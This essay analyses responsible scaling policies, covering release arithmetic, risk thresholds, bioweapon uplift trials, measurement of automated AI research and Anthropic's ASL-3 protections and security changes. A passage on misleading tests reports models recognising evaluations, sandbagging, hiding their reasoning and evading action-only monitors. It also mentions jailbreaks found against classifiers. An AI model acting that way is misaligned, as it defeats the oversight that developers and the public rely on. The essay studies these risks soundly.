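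If the safeguards prevent 99% of the harm, releasing this model untested is worth 50 and testing it first is worth 48, so the test is no longer worthwhile. Anthropic followed similar reasoning with Claude Sonnet 5, when it applied its protections against known biological weapons without determining whether the model needed them. The developer still needs good evidence that the safeguards work, so much of the effort shifts from testing the model to trying to break the safeguards.

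Society's defenses also reduce H. In its first policy, Anthropic allowed for a model to move back from ASL-3 to ASL-2 if biological or cyber defenses improved.

### What the model leaves out

In an expected value calculation, a harm of 10,000 is equivalent to losing a hundred good releases, which later successes could make up for. That is reasonable for a lawsuit or an outage, but not for a catastrophe that leaves nobody to make later releases. Withholding also has a value that the table doesn't show, because the developer can still release the model later but can't undo a disaster. If it waits until it has a test that misses only 0.5% of dangerous models, testing and releasing the model near a threshold is worth about 23.

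Withholding a model isn't completely safe either, since it can do harm before its release. Suppose there is a 1% chance that someone steals the model near a threshold and, if the model is dangerous, uses it to cause the full harm. Withholding it then has an expected harm of 50. The developer could have avoided that harm only by improving its security first or by not training the model. At the highest stakes, the important decision therefore comes before training, as METR recognized when it asked developers to have security in place before building such a model.

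The model also adds up benefits and harms regardless of who receives them. A company earns much of the benefit of a release, while the public suffers most of the harm from a catastrophe. If the developer of the new frontier model counts only 1% of the harm, it treats H as 100 instead of 10,000. Releasing the model untested then appears to be worth 98 and testing it 96, so a company acting in its own interest would skip the test. This is a good reason to agree with Christiano, who thought the public should demand more safety than developers were likely to provide voluntarily.

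Finally, the model includes only one developer, but withholding an AI system prevents much less harm if a rival releases an equivalent one a month later.

### How far ahead to plan

Someone has to design the test and the safeguards that the arithmetic takes as given, and nobody knows exactly what they should be for future models. In 2023 Anthropic decided to plan one level ahead, because it thought that definitions of all the future safety levels would almost certainly not last. It expected its own guesses about ASL-4 to differ greatly from the final version. Defining the next level would still ensure that there were always rules for the next model.

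Critics saw this as putting off the difficult part. One participant in the online dialogue *What's up with "Responsible Scaling Policies"?* called Anthropic's policy "basically an RSP IOU on the most important questions". But Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who helped draft its RSP, defended such gaps in *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023). He argued that nobody yet knew how to show that a model capable of taking over was safe, so an honest policy should leave an explicit blank for tests of such a model, to be filled in by later research.

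Leaving this kind of gap in a plan is harmless if the developer has to stop when it reaches the part that hasn't been written. A promise to fill the gap later is also stronger if it has a deadline, and Anthropic's deadline was before it first trained an ASL-3 model.

Version 2.1 removed that date in March 2025, about two months before Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections. Anthropic thought keeping the promise would add unnecessary complexity, and instead committed to reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. This reasoning had some merit, because "the next level" no longer had a clear meaning once weapons and AI research had separate thresholds.

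The same version described the more advanced capabilities that would call for ASL-4 protection but gave little detail about the protection itself. Anthropic's only firm deadline for specifying it was before training or deploying a model that reached the threshold.

That deadline is too late for anything that takes long to build. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, a developer has to start on a one-year safeguard when its models have a ninth of the effective compute at which they would need it, and on a two-year safeguard when they have 1/81. Tests go out of date quickly, and a developer loses little by designing them late. It therefore makes sense to plan slow projects, such as security against state hackers, early and to leave the details of the tests until the models are closer to needing the safeguards. Version 2.1 came nearer to settling the tests early and leaving the slow projects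 until later.

In 2026 Anthropic changed what it plans as well as when. It began requiring arguments instead of lists of controls, explaining in version 3.0 that it could not say in detail which tests or protections future models would need. A developer can set this kind of requirement much further ahead, because "Show that a well-funded team can't use this model to cause a catastrophe" will still make sense when today's classifiers are obsolete.

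But an argument also gives the developer more room to persuade itself. Anthropic was aware of a related temptation, to set standards that were easy to meet. When it announced version 3.0, it said that defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 this way would have undermined the spirit of the policy. It kept the standards demanding but made them recommendations instead of promises. In version 3, Anthropic therefore plans further ahead than in any earlier version but commits to less of the plan.

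### Setting a tolerable risk first

Simeon Campos (2023) argued in *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* that RSPs start in the wrong place. Campos worked on AI standards and had been studying safety rules in dangerous industries, especially nuclear power. In ordinary risk management, an organization first decides what likelihood and severity of harm is acceptable. It then looks systematically for everything that could go wrong, estimates each risk, and makes changes until the remaining risk is within the limit. After that, it monitors the risks and reports them to the people exposed.

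An RSP starts with capabilities instead. One of METR's examples was a model that would let the majority of people with a life sciences degree do as well at developing a bioweapon as specialists with PhDs. Campos asked why it should be the majority, and whether it would be fine if only 10% could. Nobody can answer these questions without first setting an acceptable level of risk, such as a 0.1% chance of killing more than 1% of humanity.

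He had the same objection to Anthropic's statement that an ASL-3 model was "unlikely" to be able to survive on its own in the real world. "Unlikely" could mean 1 in 10 or 1 in 1,000, and the difference matters a great deal. If a company calls an event unlikely and it happens anyway, outsiders can't tell whether the company managed the risk badly or was very unlucky.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires a reactor design to keep the estimated frequency of core damage to one in 10,000 years, and the best operating plants reach about one in a million years. Campos pointed out that engineers began making such estimates when they had little experience of serious accidents, so a lack of data is not a good reason to avoid making them.

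A fixed limit on risk can lead to a different decision from the one in the small model. Testing and releasing the new frontier model has a high expected value, but it leaves a 0.1% chance of releasing a dangerous model (a 2% chance that the model is dangerous × a 5% chance that the test misses the danger). If society tolerates only a 0.01% chance, the developer has to withhold the model, however great the benefit, until the test misses no more than 0.5% of dangerous models.

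This is a strong criticism, but the risks of a reactor are much easier to quantify. Engineers know how a reactor works and how it can fail, and Campos himself gave this as the reason they can rule out disasters with more confidence than AI developers can. He informally polled some forecasters and AI safety researchers he knew on how likely an ASL-3 system was to cause human extinction in a given year. Several answers were above 1%, and some were as high as 5%. These estimates are hard to check against experience, because even if the true figure were 5% a year, humanity would have had a 92% chance of surviving the 19 months since Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections.

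Campos also held that saying "we don't know" is a failure in risk management. Nobody could show in 2023 that the risk was acceptably low, so applying this rule strictly would have stopped frontier development, though Campos probably wouldn't have seen that as an objection to the rule.

A milder version of his proposal has more support. IAPS's *Responsible Scaling*, a comparison of Anthropic's first policy with British government guidance, recommended that AI companies define verifiable risk thresholds. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung suggest using risk thresholds when choosing capability thresholds, then deciding mainly by capabilities. This would also answer the question about the 10%. The number behind the choice might be very rough, but people outside the company could see and dispute it.

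### Learning through gradual release

OpenAI has long favored what it calls iterative deployment, which means releasing increasingly capable models, learning from how people use them, and giving society time to adapt. On this view, extra planning soon stops being useful, because real users do things that no tester thinks of. For example, Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users after months of beta testing.

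In the small model, this works when a limited release reveals the danger while causing only a fraction of the harm. Suppose a developer first releases the new frontier model to 1% of its users. This brings 1% of the benefit and, if the model is dangerous, 1% of the harm, which is enough to reveal the danger. The trial is worth 1 − 0.02 × 100 = −1. In the 98% of cases where the model is safe, the developer then releases it to everyone else and gains another 99. The whole plan is worth about 96, compared with 86.1 for testing.

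But the result depends on small harms coming before large ones. They usually do with fraud and bad medical advice, so a developer can see the first cases and respond. They may not with a biological attack, because the first successful one could be the full catastrophe. In that case the developer learns nothing from the trial until it is too late, and is effectively releasing the model untested, at an expected loss of 100. Gradual release also does nothing to stop thieves from stealing a model, or the model from sabotaging its developer, before anyone outside has used it.

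Campos used the Bing case to make the opposite point. He quoted the physicist Richard Feynman on the Challenger space shuttle, whose seals had eroded on earlier flights without a disaster. Feynman thought the erosion was a warning that the equipment wasn't working as designed, and that earlier successes guaranteed nothing unless engineers completely understood the problem. To learn from small failures, a company has to find out why they happened, which is hard when nobody understands well how the system works inside. If the company just notes that nothing terrible followed, it may become more confident for no good reason.

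RSPs can allow gradual release where it suits the danger. In version 2.1 of its policy, Anthropic proposed to consider phased deployments and tiered user access for models with advanced hacking abilities. This could give defenders time to fix weaknesses before attackers get the same tools.

### Pausing first

Some critics in 2023 thought developers had already gone too far to rely on rules that would take effect later. They wanted an immediate pause until somebody could show that further development was safe. Holden Karnofsky, who had helped METR with the framing of its proposal for RSPs, described his ideal pause in *We're Not Ready* (2023). It would cover general improvements to AI beyond the state of the art, the algorithms that contribute to them, and the production of the most useful hardware for large training runs. It would end when it was clear how to go some way further with negligible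 risk of catastrophe, and begin again before the risk became more than negligible. He thought that alternating pauses with small advances might plausibly be right for decades or more.

A pause like this is also conditional, so the disagreement was about what a developer should do when nobody knows whether continuing is safe. An RSP lets the developer continue unless test results give it a reason to stop, while a pause halts development until there is a convincing argument for resuming.

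The case for stopping first is strongest when a developer has little idea how dangerous its next model will be. Suppose H is 10,000 and the developer can't tell whether p is 2% or 50%. Testing and releasing the model is worth 86.1 if p is 2% and −199.5 if p is 50%. The developer has to be about 70% confident that p is 2% for this to be better than withholding the model. The two camps disagreed largely about whether anyone could justify that much confidence.

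Hubinger replied that most people calling for a pause hadn't said what would end it. He thought those with a condition in mind should campaign to have it written into RSPs, and that the rest were asking for a permanent stop, which he considered unrealistic at that point. In his plan, companies would first commit to stop at certain capabilities, and governments would then make the commitments compulsory. He believed that capability tests would be enough for the earlier models and that careful engineering could make the tests reliable. By the time models might be capable of taking over, developers would have to understand them well enough to rule out hidden bad intentions. Developers who couldn't do this would have to stop scaling and move resources into interpretability research.

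He also argued that companies and governments would accept a conditional rule more readily than an immediate pause, because they are more willing to give up possible future gains than gains they already have. This is probably true, but it also counts against the plan. Once a model approaches the threshold, those gains are no longer in the future, so the company has the same reason to resist a pause as it would have had at the start. Anthropic's decision in 2026 to drop its promise to pause fits this pattern, although the company gave other reasons.

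Christiano accepted more of the critics' case. He wrote that the safest action in an ideal world would be to pause immediately, and that an enforced global pause covering computing hardware would reduce risk more than even very good RSPs. But he thought such a pause was unlikely without much clearer evidence of danger. If only Western countries stopped their large training runs while chip production continued, development might move to places with laxer rules and then catch up quickly using the larger stock of chips. Because he thought the current risk was fairly low, he found it defensible to continue with a good enough plan for detecting and responding to danger.

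One reader doubted that chips would accumulate in this way, and argued that building ever larger models was what attracted investment in chip production. If so, continuing to build them under an RSP makes a later pause harder.

Christiano estimated that a very good RSP, effectively implemented, might cut the risk tenfold. He admitted that the remaining risk could still be large, and that people might reasonably object to the word "responsible" when private companies cause a 1% risk of extinction. A commenter on the Alignment Forum copy of his essay called the tenfold figure "wild" because an RSP adds little if making AI safe is easy and may not be enough if it is extremely hard.

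Both men were counting on governments. When Campos objected that there would be too little time to improve weak rules, Hubinger agreed that existing RSPs were insufficient. But he expected AI's growing economic importance to bring many new opportunities to legislate, and thought early RSPs would make stricter laws easier to pass. Several laws now require developers to publish safety frameworks. But in February 2026 Anthropic wrote that government action had been slow and that safety discussions had yet to gain meaningful traction at the US federal level.

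A review posted under Hubinger's essay at the start of 2025 concluded that the essay's title was wrong about voluntary RSPs but might be roughly right about RSPs backed by international regulation. Hubinger correctly replied that government action had always been the second step of his plan. By 2026 he had conceded that this step was extremely unlikely and that people should therefore put less weight on the plan.

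Christiano made his main concessions in his original essay, but the policy he was defending has changed a great deal since. Anthropic has dropped or weakened the four features of its first RSP that he particularly valued: the specific test results that would trigger ASL-3, the goal of protecting ASL-3 models from theft, the duty to define ASL-4 before going past ASL-3, and the early guidance on ASL-4.

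## Can tests show which side of a threshold a model is on?

When Holden Karnofsky helped METR frame its proposal in 2023, he expected that a company's tests would at some point clearly show that its model had crossed a threshold and become dangerous. He thought this would happen early enough that the company had not yet put the world at much risk, but late enough that it had a realistic chance of winning support for global action. By February 2026, Karnofsky was at Anthropic, where he had led the rewriting of its policy as version 3.0, and he no longer believed there was a single threshold of this kind.

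Karnofsky described a grey zone in which a developer can't make a good case that the risk from its model is low, but can't make a widely convincing case that the risk is high either. He thought this zone could be vast and expected to be in it for a long time. Anthropic calls this a "zone of ambiguity".

METR's escape clause asked a developer to announce that its scaling was no longer safe, but a developer in the grey zone doesn't know whether its scaling is still safe. If it pauses anyway, it has little evidence to show governments or rivals, and Karnofsky feared that most people would see the pause as a false alarm.

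The problem is partly political. A regulator that allowed only models whose makers had shown the risk to be low would block every model in the grey zone, without anyone having to prove that it was dangerous. Karnofsky admitted that he had overestimated how willing policymakers would be to assume that AI is dangerous until proven safe. Without such a rule, a lot depends on what the tests can show.

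### Biology: trials with novices

Written tests were the first to stop being useful. METR (2026) reports that by early 2025 OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Anthropic's models now pass most of the biology tests the company can run quickly and easily. But someone with the right instructions may still ruin every sample, so developers also need uplift trials to find out whether a model's answers help people do the lab work.

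Anthropic ran a trial before it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, while others could also use a Claude model without its safeguards. Each group had eight to ten people. According to the model's system card, the internet-only plans scored 25% on average and the plans written with Opus 4 scored 63%, about two and a half times as much. But one or two unusually able people can shift the average of such a small group, and a good plan doesn't show that its author could carry it out.

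In a much larger trial of practical skills, described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. They noted that earlier hands-on studies, including one by Anthropic, had at most ten participants, were short, or both. Active Site, the nonprofit behind the trial, calls it the largest and longest of its kind in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*.

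The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and had their safety classifiers switched off. Participants worked alone on five tasks in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Together, the tasks simulated building a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody gave participants protocols or told them which materials to use. The researchers mainly measured how many participants completed the three core tasks.

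| | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 people) | 6.6% (5 people) |
| Completed the cell culture task | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Completed cell culture, among people who attended at least 35 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% |

AI made no detectable difference on the main measure. The difference on the cell culture task narrowly missed statistical significance among all participants but was significant among those who attended regularly. People with AI also finished that task about six days sooner. Across four of the tasks, the AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

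When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.6, and that the probability that AI helped was about 85%. They ran this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

### Why the trial could not settle the question

Nearly everyone in the trial failed with or without AI, so it doesn't show that the risk is high. It doesn't show that the risk is low either, because there were only nine completions in total and the main result is compatible with AI cutting the completion rate to a quarter or multiplying it by 2.6. Anthropic's threshold is whether a model "significantly" helps people with a basic technical background, with no number given, so two readers could accept every figure and still disagree about whether a model had crossed it.

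A bigger trial would narrow the range. By a standard calculation, a trial would need about 250 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the 6.6% completion rate, more than three times as many as this one had. But it would still measure what novices can do in eight weeks, while the attackers Anthropic worries about might have up to a year. Its participants would also be doing a harmless substitute task and have no wish to hurt anyone. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* leaves open whether such trials overestimate or underestimate AI's real effect.

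Results also go out of date. Almost eight months passed between the first laboratory session and the date on the paper. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, as in Anthropic's example, it would have grown about fourfold in that time. Under Anthropic's earlier rules, that was enough to require a new round of testing. The results describe models from mid-2025, and developers had released stronger ones by the time the paper came out.

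In late February 2026, Karnofsky mentioned a well-resourced randomized trial whose results were still to come. He probably meant this one, although the paper is dated six days before he wrote. The day Karnofsky wrote, Anthropic said the results of an extensive laboratory trial it had supported were ambiguous, partly because of the delay.

GovAI recommends running trials about every six months, separately from companies' release schedules, and thinks a shortage of people who can run them well is a bigger obstacle than money. These trials would help assess models against the threshold for known weapons. But the threshold for novel weapons depends on whether a model could replace a world-leading specialist on a skilled team, and a trial with undergraduates provides little evidence about that. GovAI expects trials with experts to be substantially harder to design and wants researchers to start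 piloting them now.

### Automated research: measuring the company itself

Automated AI research should be easier to measure, since it happens inside the company and needs no wet lab. But it was hard to rule out that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 had reached even the old threshold, the ability to do an entry-level researcher's job.

Most of the automated tests were too easy for Opus 4.6, so Anthropic's conclusion rested mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff, METR found. Anthropic asked them whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to scaffolding and tools. In the final count, none of the 16 thought it could.

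The survey of 16 staff is weak evidence for ruling out a catastrophic risk. Even if those 16 were a random sample, about one in six of all staff might have answered yes. More seriously, the survey measured opinions about a forecast. METR (2026) concluded in May that the February Risk Report did not adequately support its finding on automated research.

The current threshold is based on the pace of progress, which Anthropic can at least estimate from data. In August, the company reported that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to The Next Web. The system card for Claude Opus 5.5, published about six weeks before METR's findings in November, estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 times.

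METR then examined the question in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic gave the evaluators internal data on training, computation and the scores of unreleased models, and let them interview staff. Mowshowitz (2026) summarizes the findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement). METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times. It thought AI probably accounted for most of the acceleration, and it saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

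Anthropic's acceleration test requires double the normal rate, so METR's best estimate is almost exactly at that threshold, and its range extends well to both sides. If effective compute normally grows ninefold a year, it would grow about 17-fold at 1.3 times the normal pace, 81-fold at double and 729-fold at triple. METR could not determine which of these situations Anthropic was in, even though its investigation was one of the most thorough that any outsider has made of an AI company. METR's comparison period may also differ from the one Anthropic uses for its threshold.

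People with access to the same findings interpreted them differently. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was speaking for herself, thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. METR said in its own review only that this was plausible, and Anthropic based its November determination on what it expected from future models.

Relying on expectations is a sensible way out of the grey zone, since a developer that waits for a clear measurement of runaway progress will get one too late. But outsiders then have little evidence with which to check the developer's forecast. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to protect information that could speed up other developers. METR could disclose that there were redactions and roughly what kind of evidence they covered. Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress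 had not sped up, apart from a jump at Mythos.

### How a test can mislead

**Weak elicitation** means a test measures the testers' skill along with the model's. In the laboratory trial, participants got useful step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but struggled with a task in which the models had to analyze DNA sequences and recommend the right materials, and often gave wrong answers. In cell culture, participants who used the models more were not significantly more likely to succeed. A skilled user with better software might have got more from the same models. The trial therefore shows fairly well what a novice working alone could do in 2025, but not what a novice could do with tools prepared by an expert.

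Outside testers face a similar problem when measuring a model's research ability. Mowshowitz quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford's rough estimate that AI companies use their models with 10,000 times as much computation as the public does. If that is even roughly right, an outside group can test the same model a company uses and still see much less than the model can do.

**Saturation** occurs when models score so close to a test's maximum that their scores no longer show which is more capable. If the longest task takes an expert eight hours, a model that can just manage eight hours of work and one that can manage a month will both get full marks. For this reason, Anthropic's tests based on set tasks no longer showed Model 2's improvement over Mythos 5. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities of public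 models are also getting harder to measure. A developer can write longer tasks, such as ones that take a month, but it then needs people to spend that long attempting them as a comparison.

**Models that recognize a test** may behave differently in it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests models before their release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered the possibility that it was in an alignment evaluation.

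The model considered that it might be in a test in 96% of cases, which was reasonable, since it was in one. This doesn't mean that it behaved better as a result. But testers usually want to compare a model's behavior when it suspects a test with its behavior when it doesn't, and only the remaining 4% of cases show the latter. Those few cases may also be unusual in other ways.

When a model is aware that it is being tested, tests of how it is inclined to behave suffer most. Tests of ability suffer only if the model deliberately does badly, which is called sandbagging. In its August Risk Report, Anthropic acknowledged that models might be aware of being tested more often than it believed.

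Testers have relied on models' written reasoning to catch such behavior, but AISI found that models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning. Models have also become better at controlling what their written reasoning shows when asked to do so. In simulated environments, recent models more often got past a monitor that could see only their actions. Some of the properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening faster than AISI had expected, according to the technical report behind these findings, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026). AISI thinks other methods can't yet fully replace monitoring models' visible reasoning.

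**Improvements after testing** make a correct result go out of date. Anthropic tried to allow for this in its staff survey by asking about the next three months instead of the present. Such forecasts usually assume that progress will continue at its recent pace. METR's estimate suggests that this pace has roughly doubled, so a safety margin expected to last six months would last about three.

Weak elicitation, sandbagging and later improvements all make a model look less dangerous than it is. But tests can also overstate the danger. A benchmark on which a model beats 94% of virologists suggests that models help novices much more than the laboratory trial found. A developer therefore can't fix its results by adding a standard correction for underestimation, because it usually doesn't know which error is larger for each test.

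### Pressure on the people who judge

When the evidence is ambiguous, the verdict depends on who is judging it and what will follow. Karnofsky, speaking from inside Anthropic, said that under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed CBRN-4 or AI R&D-5 would have required the company to pause or slow down unilaterally. He thought this could be extremely damaging to Anthropic with little visible benefit to the public, so he felt enormous pressure to conclude that the models lacked the relevant abilities and that the safeguards were on track to be strong enough. He did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable calls, but he wished it weren't in that position.

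Even if everyone is honest about the evidence, the decision to declare a threshold crossed can depend on the consequences of being wrong. Let F be the loss from declaring a crossing that hasn't happened, and M the loss from missing a real one. Declaring is the better choice when the probability of a crossing is greater than F ÷ (F + M). If F is 10 and M is 90, the probability must be above 10%. If a declaration would also stop the company's main product and F rises to 810, the probability must be above 90%, so the same test results could lead the company to declare a crossing in the first case but not in the second.

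Such pressure could have affected the survey on Opus 4.6. According to the model's system card, 5 of the 16 respondents at first gave answers suggesting that the model could already replace an entry-level researcher, or soon would. Anthropic contacted all five and concluded that they had been thinking of a different threshold or had become more pessimistic on reflection. This may well be right, since some of their other answers didn't fit with their first ones. But a survey is less reliable if the company questions people more closely when their answers are inconvenient for it.

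Changes to a threshold can raise the same suspicion. The Next Web reports that Anthropic said in August that its models may significantly help relevant attackers but do not meet its threshold for novel weapons. Under the version of that threshold written in May, a model must be able to replace a scarce specialist. Anthropic's statement doesn't prove that the models met the old threshold, which required only significant help but more severe damage. Still, Anthropic narrowed the criterion for help when it would have struggled to say confidently that its models did not meet the old one.

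Karnofsky's remedy was to make the answer less consequential for the company. Under version 3.0 and its successors, a Risk Report only has to describe the level of risk, and a high level doesn't automatically stop the company. He expected this to make honesty easier. In November 2026, Anthropic declared that it had met the automated-research threshold, which fits his view because the declaration did not by itself require a pause. But this is only one case, and METR had been examining the same question inside the company. The remedy also has a drawback, since the company may not act on a finding if nothing requires it to.

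Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, would rather make the judgments easier to check. She points out that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. Companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training has simply taught the models to do well on them. She thinks safety standards can't develop if everyone has to rely on opaque judgment, and that includes METR's findings as long as companies redact the evidence behind them.

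### Acting without an answer

Defenders of RSPs have a good reply to much of this. A rule like the one in version 2.2 adds protections whenever a crossing can't be ruled out, so the developer carries the burden of proof, and bad tests lead to more safety instead of less.

This worked fairly well for known biological weapons. Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, Karnofsky wrote that the company still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Waiting for that evidence would have left its models without the stronger protections all that time. GovAI similarly recommends that companies develop safeguards before a trial shows an urgent need for them.

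Anthropic could take the precaution because the protections existed and customers could still use the models. At the next level, it would probably have needed security against state hackers. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to achieve that within the two years in which Anthropic might reach the relevant thresholds without a pause or a comparable slowdown. Under the same rule, Anthropic might then have had to stop work for years just because it couldn't rule out that a model had crossed a threshold. Shifting the burden of proof means a company no longer gains by ignoring weak evidence of danger, but it also gives the company a strong incentive to accept poor evidence that its model is safe.

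A developer can also write a safety argument before it knows whether one is required. Anthropic (2025) did this for Claude Opus 4 in its pilot report on sabotage risk and asked METR to review the argument, although it had determined that the model was below the research threshold that would have required one. If a developer does this for every more capable model, as Anthropic later promised, the exact position of the threshold matters less, because the company has to explain its protections whether or not the model has crossed it.

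But a developer's argument that its model poses little risk still has to be well supported. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed the August 2026 version for METR. The review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal copy of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models low as of July 2026. However, they found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

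They agreed with Anthropic mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and gave less weight to safeguards or alignment training. This reason becomes weaker as models become more capable. Anthropic has to measure what its models can do to know when the reason is no longer good enough, so a written argument for safety still depends on tests that have problems.

Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would give it evidence to take to governments and other companies. Instead, it could say only that it had added protections because it wasn't sure whether a model had crossed one, and it acknowledged that this was a weak case for asking the rest of the industry to act.

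## What have companies done when a model came close to a threshold?

Anthropic added its ASL-3 protections in May 2025, as its policy required when the company couldn't rule out danger. Since then, Anthropic and OpenAI have held back several models, mostly for reasons their policies didn't cover.

### Claude Opus 4, May 2025

Anthropic concluded that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was far enough below the CBRN-3 threshold (significant help for people with basic technical training) to stay at ASL-2. But the model had improved on some tasks related to biological weapons, and Anthropic expected a later model to approach or cross the threshold. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company then decided to apply ASL-3 protections to its next top model whether or not tests showed a need. It wanted to have the protections ready early and to get practice in running them.

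That next model, Claude Opus 4, did clearly better than 3.7 Sonnet on several of the weapons-related tests, including tasks about acquiring a virus. Participants in Anthropic's uplift trial wrote much better plans with its help, and some outside red-teamers reported that it behaved qualitatively differently from any model they had tested before. Anthropic still could not say whether the model had crossed the threshold. It kept testing after the launch and said it might remove the protections if it found that the model had not.

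Version 2.2 of the policy required the protections by launch unless Anthropic could show that Opus 4 was far enough below the threshold, and it could not. In its announcement, Anthropic called the decision proactive and wrote that the policy "allows us to err on the side of caution", but only the early start was voluntary. Anthropic also had to rule out a need for ASL-4, and said it had done so. It reported no delay to the launch.

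The main new defense against misuse was Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which can block requests and answers in real time. To train them, Anthropic sorted uses of Claude into three groups: prohibited, possibly acceptable but close to dangerous, and clearly harmless. It then generated artificial examples of each. At first the classifiers covered only biological weapons.

Anthropic designed its classifiers to stop universal jailbreaks, which work across many questions. The experts it consulted thought that AI would mostly help an attacker through long projects with many questions, so a trick that extracts a single fact is much less dangerous. Slower monitoring systems looked for harmful conversations that the classifiers had missed, and Anthropic paid outsiders to find jailbreaks. These outsiders and other testers found a small number that might have worked. Anthropic said it had found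 fixes for these and could respond to new ones within days or weeks.

Anthropic also added more than 100 security controls. An employee who needed access to the model weights now had to give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission expired automatically. Another control limited how fast data could leave the systems that hold the weights. Because the weights are very large, a low limit makes them slow to steal and gives the company more time to notice. In a hypothetical case, copying one terabyte would take about 28 hours at 10 megabytes a second, but almost 12 days at one megabyte a second. Anthropic called its limits preliminary and had not yet lowered them enough to make undetected theft very difficult.

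### What the requirement changed inside Anthropic

Karnofsky joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 to work mainly on this policy. He believes Anthropic's models resist jailbreaks on these subjects better than they would have without something like an RSP. Researchers prioritized the classifiers largely because the policy pressured the company to stop jailbreaks.

He thought coordination mattered even more. Engineers had to build the classifiers into the product and keep them cheap to run. Other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless questions the classifiers had blocked, and decide who deserved an exemption. Companies that offered Claude on their own platforms had to run the same protections. Each group had other priorities and its own opinion of the danger. A public goal, with a senior employee responsible for it, gave them a reason to cooperate. Even the published description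 of the safeguards influenced discussions, because staff considering a change to a protection often pointed out that the company would have to explain it in its next update.

Karnofsky helped develop RSPs and rewrite Anthropic's, so he is not neutral. But he was arguing for dropping the old promise to pause, so he had no obvious reason to exaggerate what the old policy had achieved. He does credit the public goal more than the threat of a pause, which suits his argument. He was also unsure whether this protection against jailbreaks had been worth the effort.

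He thought the policy had a mixed effect on security. It led Anthropic to expand its security work faster and to focus on preventing the theft of model weights, especially by limiting outgoing data. He approved of the faster expansion but suspected that the company had neglected many small, unglamorous improvements that would have protected it against a wider range of attacks.

Anthropic's staff also disagreed about what ASL-3 security meant. Some thought that even a technically skilled employee with authorized access should be unable to steal the weights, which Karnofsky considered unrealistic in the time available. Others thought the standard didn't cover such employees, and he believed Anthropic probably met this lower standard even without the limits on outgoing data.

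### Changing the standard before the launch

On May 14, 2025, eight days before it released Opus 4, Anthropic settled the disagreement in favor of the looser reading. Version 2.2 of its policy excluded insiders with access to systems that process the weights. According to Anthropic's changelog, the only insiders the standard had explicitly excluded before then were highly sophisticated ones compromised by a state.

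The timing made critics suspect that Anthropic's security met the new standard but not the old one. If Anthropic had found before May 14 that it couldn't rule out that Opus 4 had reached the threshold, it had to meet the old standard or use equivalent interim measures. It may have done so, but outsiders couldn't check.

Critics also argued that leaving out these insiders weakens protection against everyone else, because criminal hackers often take over employees' accounts to get in. The rule requiring a second person's approval reduces this risk, since a thief with one stolen account would still need someone else to agree. Anthropic had not said how many employees the exclusion covered.

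Anthropic had argued that insider theft was not the main danger at this threshold. But Karnofsky's account suggests that Anthropic could not have met the stricter reading of its old policy in time. If that reading was correct, changing the policy allowed Anthropic to avoid delaying or restricting Opus 4.

Critics of the launch also complained that Anthropic had not specified the ASL-4 safeguards, despite promising in 2023 to define that level in advance. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy outdated. Anthropic had tested Opus 4 against the next thresholds. It had also withdrawn the promise in March, so it broke no rule still in force, but anyone who had relied on the promise got less than Anthropic had offered.

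Anthropic left Claude Sonnet 4, a weaker model, at ASL-2, but some critics doubted that it could rule out the model having reached the ASL-3 threshold. Anthropic replied in its report that Sonnet 4 had improved only modestly and did not come near the threshold. The critics thought the tests were too uncertain to support that conclusion, especially because models already outperformed virologists on some of them.

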